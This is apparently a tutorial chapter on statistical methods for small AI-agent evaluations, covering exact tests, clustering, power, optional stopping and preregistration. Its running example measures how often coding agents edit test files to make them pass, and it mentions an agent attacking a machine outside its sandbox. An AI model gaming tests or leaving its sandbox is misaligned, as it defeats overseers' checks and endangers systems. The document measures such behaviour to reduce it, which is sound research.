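In the worked example, the observed outcomes alone limit the average effect to between a 75-point reduction and a 25-point increase. The exact 95 percent interval is a reduction of 8 to 71 points. Because this interval excludes zero, the result is evidence that the treatment changed the average outcome, not just some individual outcomes.

Zhang's algorithm needs at most $8\log_2 n$ tests for $n$ trials in pairs, or about 37 for 24 trials. For 24 trials in six blocks of four, the best general method that Zhang cites could need on the order of 400 million tests, although many of the tables are equivalent and a program can skip the repeats.

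Simpler methods give somewhat different answers for the same data:

| Method | 95% interval for the reduction, in points |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation, ignoring blocks | 16 to 84 |
| $t$ interval from the six block differences | 17 to 83 |
| Regression with a term for each block | 11 to 89 |
| Bayesian, uniform priors, ignoring blocks | about 9 to 72 |
| Exact, from randomisation tests | 8 to 71 |

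The two-sided p-value of 0.045 only just rules out zero, so lower limits of 11 to 17 points seem too high. The large-sample version of the blocked test has the same problem, giving a two-sided p-value of 0.020. These methods assume the estimate follows a smooth bell curve, but here it can take only a few widely spaced values. They must also estimate the curve's spread from very little data.

The estimated standard error can be zero. In the example with edits of 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, the difference is 50 points in every block, so the $t$ interval runs from 50 to 50. Similarly, if none of twelve agents edits the tests, the normal approximation for that single rate gives an interval from 0 to 0.

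Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies using the bell curve for large samples. They simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3 to 100 questions each, knowing the true rate in every case. Even with 100 questions, the 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time, and smaller evaluations did worse. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed data, also contained the true rate less than 95 percent of the time.

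For a single rate, they recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which remains sensible near 0 and 1. The Wilson interval for 4 of 12 runs is 14 to 61 percent, and for 10 of 12 runs it is 55 to 95 percent. These intervals overlap slightly even though the exact test finds a difference, so checking for overlap can't replace analysing the difference itself. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the Wilson interval's coverage is usually within 2.5 points of the target, but can drop to 89 percent in an extreme case with 11 observations and a true rate of 95 percent.

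For comparing two models on the same questions, Bowyer and colleagues favour a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing. Their main simulations help the method by drawing the true rates from the same uniform distribution it assumes. With other distributions, the method generally still did no worse than the normal approximation.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, agrees about the bootstrap, based on simulations of evaluations with fewer than 100 items, but reports that a Bayesian method for paired yes-or-no results gets worse beyond about 125 items. Arawjo's software also does not report statistics for fewer than 15 items. That minimum is a reasonable warning about intervals from six blocks, but it isn't a reason to reject the exact test, whose error rate is guaranteed at any sample size. Krishnamachari recommends the bootstrap to engineering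 students for skewed measurements such as delays, but warns that it depends on a representative sample. The simulations are a good reason to avoid the bootstrap with six blocks of yes-or-no outcomes.

According to *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024), the usual robust standard errors from a regression that leaves out the blocks are generally too large, so the experimenter loses the precision gained by blocking.

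### Repeated calls are not extra trials

Many evaluations record several rows of data for each trial. Suppose a model grades each of the 24 transcripts five times and always gives the same answer. Edits then appear in 50 of 60 rows without the sentence and 20 of 60 with it, and a test that treats the rows as independent gives a p-value below one in a million. The repeated grades add no evidence about the sentence's effect, because there were still only 24 random assignments. Krishnamachari recommends reducing each independent unit to one number before doing any statistics, which brings the p-value back to 0.023.

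The same mistake can go unnoticed in how conditions were assigned. Suppose the experimenter assigned each session as a whole to one condition, and the three sessions without the sentence had 4, 3 and 3 edits out of four, while the three with it had 2, 1 and 1. The totals are again 10 of 12 and 4 of 12. But there are only 20 ways to assign three of the six sessions to each condition, so even this perfect separation gives a one-sided p-value of 1/20 and a two-sided one of 0.10, the lowest this design can produce.

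The design effect shows how much similar observations are worth. If observations come in groups of $m$ and have correlation $\rho$ within a group, the effective sample size is

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked this idea on real results. One test used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates variants of school mathematics questions from templates. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each draw had ten variants of each of ten templates. Intervals that treated the problems as independent stayed about 13.5 points wide, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99 to 51 percent. The correlation between variants of the same template was about 0.74, so by the formula the 100 problems from ten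 templates gave about as much information as 13 independent ones.

Tasks from the same software repository had much less in common. On SWE-bench Verified, a typical agent's results varied so little between repositories that 40 tasks from two of them gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. The size of the correction therefore has to be estimated from data. A study with very few groups can't provide that estimate itself, because resampling two repositories reveals little about how repositories differ. Qiu instead estimated the correlation from earlier results and widened the intervals accordingly, which restored coverage to between 93 and 98 percent for ordinary success rates.

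Other evaluations also show wider intervals when the analysis accounts for grouping. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tested models on games in which repeated trials shared a prompt and a history. Intervals that accounted for this grouping were typically 4.1 times as wide as those that ignored it, and 7.6 times as wide when the study pooled all its models. An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so an interval 4.1 times as wide corresponds to a sample about one-seventeenth the size. Earlier work cited in *evalci* (2026), which describes a software package for comparing models, found that standard errors that account for repeated answers to the same question can be more than three times as large as those that don't.

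Blocking by task cancels differences in how tempting the tasks are, but not differences in how well the sentence works. This matters when the researcher wants to know about tasks of this kind in general and not only the six she used. If the true effect varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, six tasks leave a standard error of at least

$$\frac{30}{\sqrt6}\approx 12\text{ points}$$

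even with thousands of trials per task. The $t$ interval from the six block differences is the simplest one that allows for this variation. It came out fairly narrow in the worked result, at 17 to 83 points, because the six differences happened to agree well. With so few tasks, another set could easily have produced a much wider interval.

### What a study of this size can resolve

A study's power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size. To have 80 percent power in a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, the true difference must be about

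$$(1.96+0.84)\times\text{standard error}$$

The 1.96 is the number of standard errors an estimate needs to be significant. The 0.84 is how many standard errors above that threshold the true effect must be for four-fifths of estimates to exceed it.

The test-file study could therefore reliably detect a difference of about 57 points without blocking (standard error 0.20) and about 44 points with it (standard error 0.16). These figures are slightly too low because they use the normal approximation. Prasad and colleagues saw cheating fall by six points after adding a rule, which is about one-seventh of the smallest difference the blocked study could detect.

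If no agent with the sentence edits the tests, Fisher's two-sided test gives a p-value below 0.05 only when at least five of the twelve agents without the sentence edit them. With four, the p-value is 0.09.

When power is low, significant results also tend to overstate the effect. Suppose the sentence really reduces edits by 20 points. With a standard error of 16 points, an estimate would have to be about 31 points or more to be significant, and roughly one study in four would produce one that large. Every such study that found a reduction would overstate it by at least half. A surprisingly large effect from 24 trials is therefore a reason to repeat the study before relying on the size of the estimate.

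In a small study, even a doubling of the completion rate can be weak evidence of improvement. In results published by the UK AI Security Institute in May 2026, one set of ten attempts at a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into, had three completions and another had six. If the 20 attempts were independent, Fisher's test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.37. An interval for the difference built from the two Wilson intervals, a method that Bowyer and colleagues prefer to the normal approximation, runs from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 60, so the data are compatible with a large improvement, no change or a slight decline.

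A p-value of 0.37 is therefore not evidence that the two rates are equal. Similarly, if six of the twelve agents in each condition of the test-file study edited the tests, the estimated effect would be zero. But with a standard error of 0.16, the 95 percent interval would extend about 33 points in either direction. The researcher could report that she detected no effect and that a reduction of 50 points is unlikely. She couldn't conclude that the sentence is useless, because it might still prevent edits in one trial out of five.

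To claim that the sentence makes no important difference, she would have to set the smallest difference that matters before the study and then show that the whole interval lies inside that margin. With 24 trials, this would work only for a margin of more than about 33 points, and few people would call a difference that large unimportant. Similarly, even if none of the twelve agents with the sentence edited the tests, the Wilson interval for the true rate would still extend to 24 percent.

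## Fixing the number of trials and limiting early stopping

The p-value of 0.023 for the test-file study is valid only if the experimenter settled on 24 trials before she saw any results. If she checks the results as they come in and stops once they look convincing, a practice called optional stopping, a sentence that does nothing will seem to work more often than the p-value suggests. People do this in good faith. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) cite a survey in which about 70 percent of behavioural scientists admitted letting interim results decide when they stopped, and report that many of their own colleagues thought this made almost no difference.

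### What looking early does

The effect is easiest to count in pairs of trials on the same task, one with the sentence and one without. As in McNemar's test, only pairs with different outcomes count. A differing pair is a win if only the agent without the sentence edited the tests. If the sentence has no effect, each differing pair has a 50% chance of being a win, and the one-sided sign test gives the probability of getting at least as many wins as were observed.

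With 12 differing pairs, the experimenter needs 10 wins to get a p-value below 5 percent, since nine would give 7.3 percent. If she tests once, at the end, she will find a false effect with probability

$$\frac{66+12+1}{4096}=\frac{79}{4096}\approx 0.019$$

Now suppose she tests after every pair and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 5 percent. Five straight wins are enough, because their probability is 1/32, or 3.1 percent. If she has had one loss she can stop at seven wins in eight pairs, and with two losses at nine wins in eleven:

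| She stops after | Wins | Sequences that stop here for the first time | Out of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pairs | 5 | 1 of 32 | 128 |
| 8 pairs | 7 | 5 of 256 | 80 |
| 11 pairs | 9 | 25 of 2,048 | 50 |

The twelfth pair doesn't increase the total, because any sequence with 10 wins in 12 has already met one of these conditions. The total is 258/4096, or 6.3 percent, over three times the rate for a single test. If she allows up to 24 differing pairs, the total rises to 11 percent, compared with 3.2 percent for one test at the end.

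These rates are fairly low because a sign test on a few pairs has few possible results, and most looks can't produce a new false alarm. Repeated looks raise the error rate more when outcomes are on a continuous scale. According to the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*, Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and a colleague calculated in 1969 that five equally spaced looks raise a 5 percent error rate to 14.2 percent. A hundred looks raise it to 37.4 percent and a thousand to 53.0 percent. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) gives a rate of nearly 20 percent for ten looks, citing a note McPherson wrote for doctors.

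Extending a study after a disappointing result also raises the false-positive rate. Simmons and colleagues simulated a researcher who tests after 20 observations per condition and, if the result isn't significant, collects 10 more per condition and tests again. Her false-positive rate is 7.7 percent. If she starts testing at 10 observations per condition and repeats the test after every further observation per condition up to 50, the rate is 22.1 percent. Testing after every 20 further observations per condition instead lowers it only to 12.7 percent.

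"False-Positive Psychology" (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) recommends at least 20 observations per condition unless the cost of collecting data is a compelling reason for fewer. One reason is that a very small sample makes readers suspect that the experimenter stopped when the results looked favorable. The test-file study has only 12 observations per condition, so its experimenter should justify that number in her plan before running any trials.

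### Inflated estimates and broken blocks

Early stopping also exaggerates real effects. Suppose the sentence wins 65 percent of differing pairs. An experimenter who tests after every pair will stop before the twelfth in about 27 percent of studies, and the average win rate in those studies will be 92 percent. The average is this high because stopping that early requires a win rate of at least 82 percent, or nine wins in eleven pairs.

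Stopping in the middle of a block undoes the balance that blocking provides. Say the sentence has no effect, and the experimenter stops after four complete blocks and two trials of the fifth. With probability one-third, those two trials had the same condition. If both had the sentence, and the fifth task tempts agents to edit the tests 90 percent of the time compared with 40 percent for the others, the expected rate with the sentence is

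$$\frac{8\times 40+2\times 90}{10}=50\text{ percent}$$

while the rate without it is 40 percent. The experimenter would see a harmful effect of 10 points that comes entirely from the fifth task.

A researcher who adds trials only to the condition that looks promising can also bias the comparison. Suppose agents edit the tests in 50 percent of trials on the first day and 30 percent on the second, whether or not their instructions include the sentence. She runs 12 trials of each condition on the first day, then 12 more with the sentence on the second. The expected rate is now 40 percent with the sentence and 50 percent without it, because only trials with the sentence ran on the second day.

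Every look should therefore come between complete blocks, and every extension should consist of whole blocks that contain both conditions.

### Three promising changes that nobody could confirm

Choosing whichever of several versions looks best produces the same kind of error as stopping when the results look best. The record of drydock-eval, the kit for testing small coding agents, shows this over three rounds of development. Nguyen was preparing an agent for a competition that scored it on hidden programming tasks, at most once a day. To try to improve the agent, he first changed its prompt, then changed how it edited files, and finally added a step for a second agent.

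Each round began with a screen, in which several variants and the unchanged agent ran in one queue, twice each on the same 48 tasks. The variant that solved the most became the candidate. In a confirmation, the candidate and the unchanged agent then ran four times each on tasks not used in the screen. Nguyen registered the tasks, the analysis and the rule for success before the confirmation began, and nobody read the outcomes until it was over.

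The rule required a gain of at least 3.45 percentage points, equal to two of the competition's 58 public tasks, and a one-sided p-value of at most 0.025 from a test that treated each software repository as a unit. At least three repositories had to gain, and the overall gain had to stay positive when any one of them was left out. The candidate also could not take more than 1.2 times as long or cause more infrastructure errors. No repository could lose the equivalent of two tasks, but this condition applied only in the first round.

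| Change | Variants in the screen | Screen: candidate and baseline, of 96 runs | Lead | Confirmation: candidate and baseline | Gain | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 5 | 25 and 19 | +6.2 points | 62 and 63 of 288 | −0.35 points | 0.60 |
| File editing | 2 | 22 and 21 | +1.0 | 101 and 103 of 512 | −0.39 | 0.60 |
| Second agent | 2 | 25 and 20 | +5.2 | 118 and 97 of 512 | +4.10 | 0.04 |

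None of the three passed, and the screens had given little reason to expect that they would. By Nguyen's estimate, if all the variants were equal to the unchanged agent, the best of five would lead it by 2.4 points on average and the best of two by 1.2 points. Under the same assumption, leads as large as the ones he saw would occur with probabilities of 0.09, 0.59 and 0.10. All five variants in the first screen beat the baseline, but they were compared with the same single baseline result. That result, 19 solved runs, was the lowest of the three the unchanged agent produced on those tasks, which made all five variants look better.

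Even smaller pilots preceded the second and third screens. The variant that did best in one pilot, solving 7 of 15 tasks, then solved fewer tasks than the unchanged agent in the screen. Nguyen saw a similar result with a larger model. A new design solved 20 of 30 tasks and a public agent solved 17, but on 40 further tasks a revised version of the design solved 19 and the public agent solved 20.

The rule may have rejected a real improvement in the third round. The candidate's 21 extra solved runs amount to 2.9 standard deviations of the noise between repeated runs, so the two versions very probably differ on those 128 tasks. It is less clear whether the gain would carry over to other software. Most of it came from three repositories, which is why the test by repository gave a weaker result. Nguyen had also estimated in advance that a confirmation of this size would detect a true gain of 3.45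 points only about half the time. The result is therefore fairly reported as "not confirmed" rather than "no effect".

The third round also reused the 128 tasks from the second, and Nguyen built the candidate after learning the second round's result. He disclosed both facts when he registered the test. Another confirmation would need fresh tasks, but only 100 of his 579 usable tasks had never been part of an experiment, and 68 of those came from a single repository.

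Nguyen also simulated a researcher dropping the worst tasks after seeing the outcomes. A useless candidate would pass in 32 to 41 percent of cases, compared with at most 1.9 percent if all tasks were kept and it had no effect on any of them. An experimenter who ends the test-file study one task early because the last task "isn't working" makes the same choice on a smaller scale.

### Stopping and resizing without seeing the difference

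Some reasons for stopping have nothing to do with which condition is ahead. If an agent attacks a machine outside its sandbox, someone has to stop the study at once, even if the planned trials aren't finished. If the equipment breaks, the study has to pause. Neither decision biases the comparison as long as it doesn't depend on the results under each condition. But if dangerous behaviour occurs mainly under one condition, researchers should report the stop as a result of the study.

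Nguyen's earlier experiment on four prompt differences shows how to handle breakdowns. Its 4,620 runs stopped unexpectedly three times: once when the software hit a limit on open files, once when an outside signal ended it, and once when the machine ran out of memory. Each restart ran only the jobs that had never started, and the team repeated the 24 interrupted jobs once. Nobody saw any outcomes before a cut-off time fixed in advance, so nobody could have timed a restart to suit the results.

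Researchers have a stronger reason to look at results early in medical trials than in AI studies. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a textbook chapter, explains that patients may be receiving a treatment that the accumulated evidence could already show is inferior. Running another trial of a coding agent in a sandbox harms nobody, so in most AI studies researchers look early only to save money and time, which makes it easier to decide not to look.

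An experimenter may also change the size of the study after seeing the pooled outcomes, meaning the total number of edits without the conditions. The total matters because the number of trials needed depends on the overall edit rate $\bar p$. To detect a difference $d$ with 80 percent power, ignoring any gain from blocking, each condition needs about

$$n=\frac{2\,\bar p(1-\bar p)(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

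trials. For a difference of 30 points, that is 22 trials per condition if the overall rate is 15 percent, but 44 if it is 50 percent. Suppose the experimenter planned 11 blocks because she expected a rate of 15 percent. If a script reports after six blocks that agents edited the tests in half of all trials, she can extend the study to 22 blocks.

The exact test remains valid after such a change. If the sentence does nothing, every trial would have had the same outcome under any assignment, so the experimenter would have seen the same totals and made the same decision. She can still enumerate all the assignments that the longer schedule allowed. The main drawback is the extra trials, but the totals can also hint at whether the sentence works. If she expects it to prevent every edit and sees exactly two edits in every block of four, she may guess that it does. A total over several blocks reveals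 less than a list of block totals, and either reveals far less than the transcripts.

She may also plan to continue until 12 pairs have differed, because she can't tell which condition did better just from knowing that a pair's outcomes differ. If agents edit the tests half the time under either condition, only about half the pairs will differ, so she will need about 24 pairs, or 48 trials.

She can also stop once success has become impossible. If she needs 10 wins in 12 differing pairs, she can stop at the third loss. A sentence that has no effect will reach its third loss after about six differing pairs on average, so this rule cuts the study roughly in half without adding false positives. A script should apply the rule so that nobody sees the running score. The drawback is that a study stopped early gives a poor estimate of the effect.

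### Planned looks with stricter thresholds

An experimenter who wants to stop early for a positive result can plan when to look at the data and require stronger evidence than usual each time. According to McPherson's note, requiring a p-value below 1.07 percent at each of ten looks keeps the overall error rate at 5 percent. Gluud and Thorlund report that McPherson insisted that the protocol should state the number and timing of the looks.

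The two best-known schemes divide the permitted error differently among the looks. Stuart Pocock's uses the same threshold at every look, which is 2.9 percent if there are two equally spaced looks. The scheme by Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming starts with a very strict threshold and ends close to the usual 5 percent. Its thresholds for the same two looks are 0.5 percent and 4.8 percent. Clinical statisticians argued about such choices for two decades before most came to favour strict early thresholds.

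The test-file study shows how these schemes can affect a result when there are few trials. Suppose the experimenter had planned a look after three of the six blocks. In the worked result, those blocks had three, two and two edits in total, of which one, none and one were with the sentence. The two-sided p-value at that point is 0.28, so she would have continued under either scheme. The final two-sided p-value is 0.045, which passes the O'Brien–Fleming threshold but fails Pocock's. Planning the look under Pocock's scheme would therefore have made her result non-significant, even though the look didn't stop the study.

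But the O'Brien–Fleming look could not have ended the study early. Three blocks of four allow 216 assignments, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/216, or 0.9 percent, which is above the first threshold of 0.5 percent. Before planning a look, an experimenter should check that some realistic result would let her stop.

In a very small study, she can also count the error rate directly instead of using thresholds meant for large samples. With pairs, suppose she looks after six differing pairs and stops if all six are wins, and otherwise continues to 12 and requires 10 wins. Of the 4,096 sequences, 64 begin with six wins and 79 have at least 10 wins in total, and 22 do both. The error rate is

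$$\frac{64+79-22}{4096}=\frac{121}{4096}\approx 0.030$$

This is still below 5 percent, so she can check the results once early without raising the final requirement. A single test at 12 pairs used only 1.9 of the permitted 5 percentage points, and the early check uses some of the remaining 3.1.

### Tests that allow a look at any time

Anytime-valid tests let the experimenter check the results after every pair, stop when she likes, or continue past the planned end. The simplest version is a series of bets. She starts with one unit of imaginary money and, for each pair whose outcomes differ, stakes part of it at even odds that the sentence will win. She claims an effect if her total ever reaches 20 units.

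If the sentence does nothing, every bet is fair, so no stopping rule can raise her expected wealth above 1. If she had more than a 5 percent chance of reaching 20, she could plan to stop there, and her expected wealth would exceed 1. Her chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5 percent, however often she looks.

Say she always stakes half her wealth. A win multiplies it by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. Seven straight wins give 17.1, and the eighth takes her past the target:

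$$1.5^8\approx 25.6$$

A single test planned for five differing pairs needs only five straight wins. The betting test needs three more because it lets her look at the results at any time. If she staked everything on each pair, she would reach 32 after five wins, but one loss would leave her with nothing and end the study. She may change the stake along the way, provided she sets it before each outcome.

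The next table compares the rules when the study ends after at most 12 differing pairs. The last column assumes that the sentence really wins 80 percent of them.

| Rule | What counts as an effect | False effects | True effects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test at the end | 10 of 12 | 1.9% | 56% |
| Planned looks after 6 and 12 | 6 of 6, or 10 of 12 | 3.0% | 58% |
| Betting half on each pair | 8 of 8, or 10 of 11 | 0.8% | 34% |
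| Unplanned test after every pair | 5 of 5, 7 of 8, or 9 of 11 | 6.3% | 67% |

The betting test performs poorly with 12 pairs because it guards against false positives from extra looks at the data, which the experimenter never takes. It performs better if she can continue past 12 pairs. With up to 24 differing pairs, it detects the effect in 85 percent of studies, compared with 91 percent for a single test at the end, but it stops after an average of 15.5 pairs instead of 24.

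Blocks of four can use the same idea, with one bet per block. If a block has one or three edits, the experimenter can multiply her wealth by 1.5 when the trials with the sentence have the lower possible number of them and by 0.5 when they have the higher. If a block has two edits, she can multiply by 3 when both occurred without the sentence, by 5/8 when there was one in each condition, and by 1/2 when both occurred with it. With the probabilities from the exact test, this bet is fair too:

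$$\tfrac16\times 3+\tfrac23\times\tfrac58+\tfrac16\times\tfrac12=1$$

A block in which all four agents behave alike leaves her wealth unchanged.

With the worked result, her wealth after each of the six blocks is 1.5, 4.5, 2.8, 4.2, 6.3 and 9.5. At 9.5 she can't claim an effect, though the planned test gave a one-sided p-value of 0.023. But she may run more blocks, which the planned test doesn't allow. Two more blocks that each multiply her wealth by 1.5 would take it to 21.4.

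She should keep one betting account for the whole study. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) compares a pooled anytime-valid interval with one made by combining separate intervals for $J$ equally weighted groups. In the simplest case, the combined interval is at least $\sqrt J$ times as wide as the pooled one. With six tasks, it would be at least 2.4 times as wide, and the study would need roughly six times as many trials to reach a conclusion. Separate intervals make sense only if she needs to report each task individually.

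### The Bayesian case for stopping at will

Some statisticians reject the idea that looking at results during a study requires a statistical penalty. In a Bayesian analysis, the researcher starts with a prior distribution, which describes what they believed beforehand, and updates it with the data to get a posterior distribution. The posterior depends only on the prior and the data, so the reason for stopping doesn't affect it. This is known as the Stopping Rule Principle.

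For example, two experimenters might each see nine wins and three losses, with a loss in the last pair. One had planned to stop after 12 differing pairs, so her one-sided p-value is 299/4096, or 7.3 percent. The other had planned to stop at the third loss, so his is 67/2048, or 3.3 percent. Only his result is significant at the 5 percent level, even though the observations are identical. With a uniform prior on the win rate, both get the same posterior probability, 95.4 percent, that the sentence wins more often than it loses.

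Anscombe (1963) argued for this view in *Sequential Medical Trials*, a long review of Armitage's book of the same name. He considered error rates over imaginary repetitions of an experiment inappropriate for interpreting data, and wanted to replace them with the likelihood principle. Under this principle, all the evidence in an experiment lies in how probable each hypothesis makes the actual observations.

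The usual objection is that a Bayesian who stops when the results look favourable still makes false claims. Suppose the sentence does nothing, and the experimenter stops as soon as the posterior probability that it helps exceeds 95 percent. With the uniform prior, four straight wins are enough. She will stop and claim an effect within 12 differing pairs in 544 of the 4,096 possible sequences, or 13.3 percent, twice the rate for the repeated sign test.

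A Bayesian can answer that this counts only studies in which the sentence is useless. If true win rates varied as the prior describes, claims made at 95 percent would be right at least 95 percent of the time, whenever the experimenter stopped. That is correct, but it depends entirely on the prior. A uniform prior gives no probability to a win rate of exactly one-half, yet many small changes to an agent's instructions probably do almost nothing. Someone who believes that should put much of the prior near one-half, and will then need more wins before stopping. A sceptical reader has no reason to accept a prior chosen by the person who hopes the sentence works, so a Bayesian study should still report its error rate when the sentence has no effect.

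The choice of stopping rule also matters within the Bayesian approach. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops sampling when an estimate is precise enough. This rule doesn't depend on one condition getting ahead, so it leaves less room for researchers to stop when the results look the way they hoped. The tool also has a safeguard for rare events, and studies of rare cheating need similar caution. When a model seems to succeed less than 1 percent of the time, the tool treats the interval as five times wider than it is, so that it keeps sampling in case a rare success has yet to appear.

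In a simulation Pilditch reports, the method's intervals contained the true value only about 80 percent of the time, rather than the intended 94 percent. Pilditch also notes that the method assumes the order of the observations carries no information, and that drift in the model during an evaluation can make the method's stopping decisions unreliable. Including both conditions in every block protects the comparison between them from drift, but does not protect the estimate of either condition's rate.

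### Whether the reported savings carry over

Sequential methods may greatly reduce the amount of testing needed in AI evaluation. In nine tests of optstop, each with about 200 questions asked ten times, the tool would have skipped 57 to 97 percent of the planned trials, changing scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies Pocock's approach to 206 models on a leaderboard and reports a saving of 80 percent for users who accept an interval of plus or minus 2.5 points. *CELEUS* (2026) uses an anytime-valid betting method and reports reaching its target precision with 54 to 62 percent fewer questions than competing methods.

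These savings come from evaluations with far more trials than their purpose required, and a study with a few dozen trials has no such surplus. Arviv and colleagues begin with 600 examples and add 100 at a time. Their thresholds also assume a roughly normal distribution, which requires a large sample. Optstop's default target in its tests was an interval 5 points wide. For a yes-or-no outcome that occurs half the time, a simple 97 percent interval is still about 44 points wide after 24 independent trials, and reaching the target takes nearly 1,900. Optstop has a second rule that stops when the interval has almost stopped shrinking, but in a small study that would only show that progress was slow. Pilditch also warns that early stopping saves less in leaner designs.

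The obstacle for *CELEUS* is in its mathematics. The method picks questions from a fixed pool of $N$ and estimates the model's score on the whole pool. To say anything about questions outside the pool, it widens the interval on each side by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha_2)}{2N}}$$

for scores between 0 and 1, where $\alpha_2$ is the share of the permitted error set aside for this step. With $\alpha_2=0.025$, that is 1.5 points for a pool of 10,000 questions but 30 points for a pool of 24, even if the model answers all of them. The method also chooses later questions according to what it has already learned, whereas a blocked study fixes its schedule beforehand.

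When the effect is large, the test-file study can still save some trials by stopping early, as the betting example did after 15.5 pairs instead of 24. It can save more by also stopping when success has become impossible. For a modest effect, the sensible choices are to plan more blocks from the start or to accept that the study may not detect it.

### Writing the rule down

The first of six requirements that Simmons and colleagues set for researchers is to decide when data collection will end before it begins, and to report the rule. They don't mind if it is arbitrary. "As many as we can collect before the end of the semester" is acceptable, provided the researchers chose it in advance. For the test-file study, the experimenter can register the rule with the hash of the schedule:

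1. The study consists of six blocks of four trials and ends after the sixth block.
2. Until then, a script shows the experimenter only which trials have finished and which have faults.
3. After the third block, the script reports the total number of edits. If it is 0, 1, 11 or 12 of 12, the tasks can't separate the conditions and she ends the study as uninformative.
4. She won't add trials to this study afterwards. If the result is unclear, she will run a second study with new blocks and report both.
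5. Faults, repeats and any emergency stop go into the log, with the time and the reason.

The second study in item 4 takes more work than adding a few trials to the first, but it gives its own valid p-value, as Nguyen's confirmations did.

A registered rule can also end part of a study after a pilot. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, examined how a simulated customer's language affects how often an agent's behaviour breaks down during a task. He planned to include an agent from another company in a second set of tasks. In the pilot, that agent broke down in none of 120 runs, so he dropped it under a stopping rule he had registered and reported the change as a deviation from the original design. Because the agent broke down in neither language, a difference between languages could not have influenced the decision. But dropping the agent halved the experiment and left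 open whether the effect occurs in models from other companies. If Chen had not reported the change, readers would have known only about agents that break down and might have thought the problem more general than it is.

Registration can't undo choices the researcher made while trying out prompts on the same model. A 2026 preprint proposes a stricter commitment for research using language models. The researcher settles the prompts and the analysis on current models, registers them with a list of eligible future models, and runs the decisive test on the first of these to appear. Because that model doesn't exist yet when she registers, she can't have tuned anything to it. In a test with 20 models and two tasks with known answers, the procedure would have stopped a deliberately tuned false result from carrying over to the new model in about 73 percent of cases. In a registered trial of the procedure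 itself, six of seven such results failed on the next model.

That leaves about a quarter of the false results in place, and the procedure doesn't suit every question equally well. A company that wants to know whether the test-file sentence works on the agent it already uses can't wait for a different model. If the sentence fails on the new model, nobody can tell whether the first effect was false or the two models behave differently. The registration also has to fix the number of trials, since a researcher can stop when the results look favorable as easily on a new model as on an old one.
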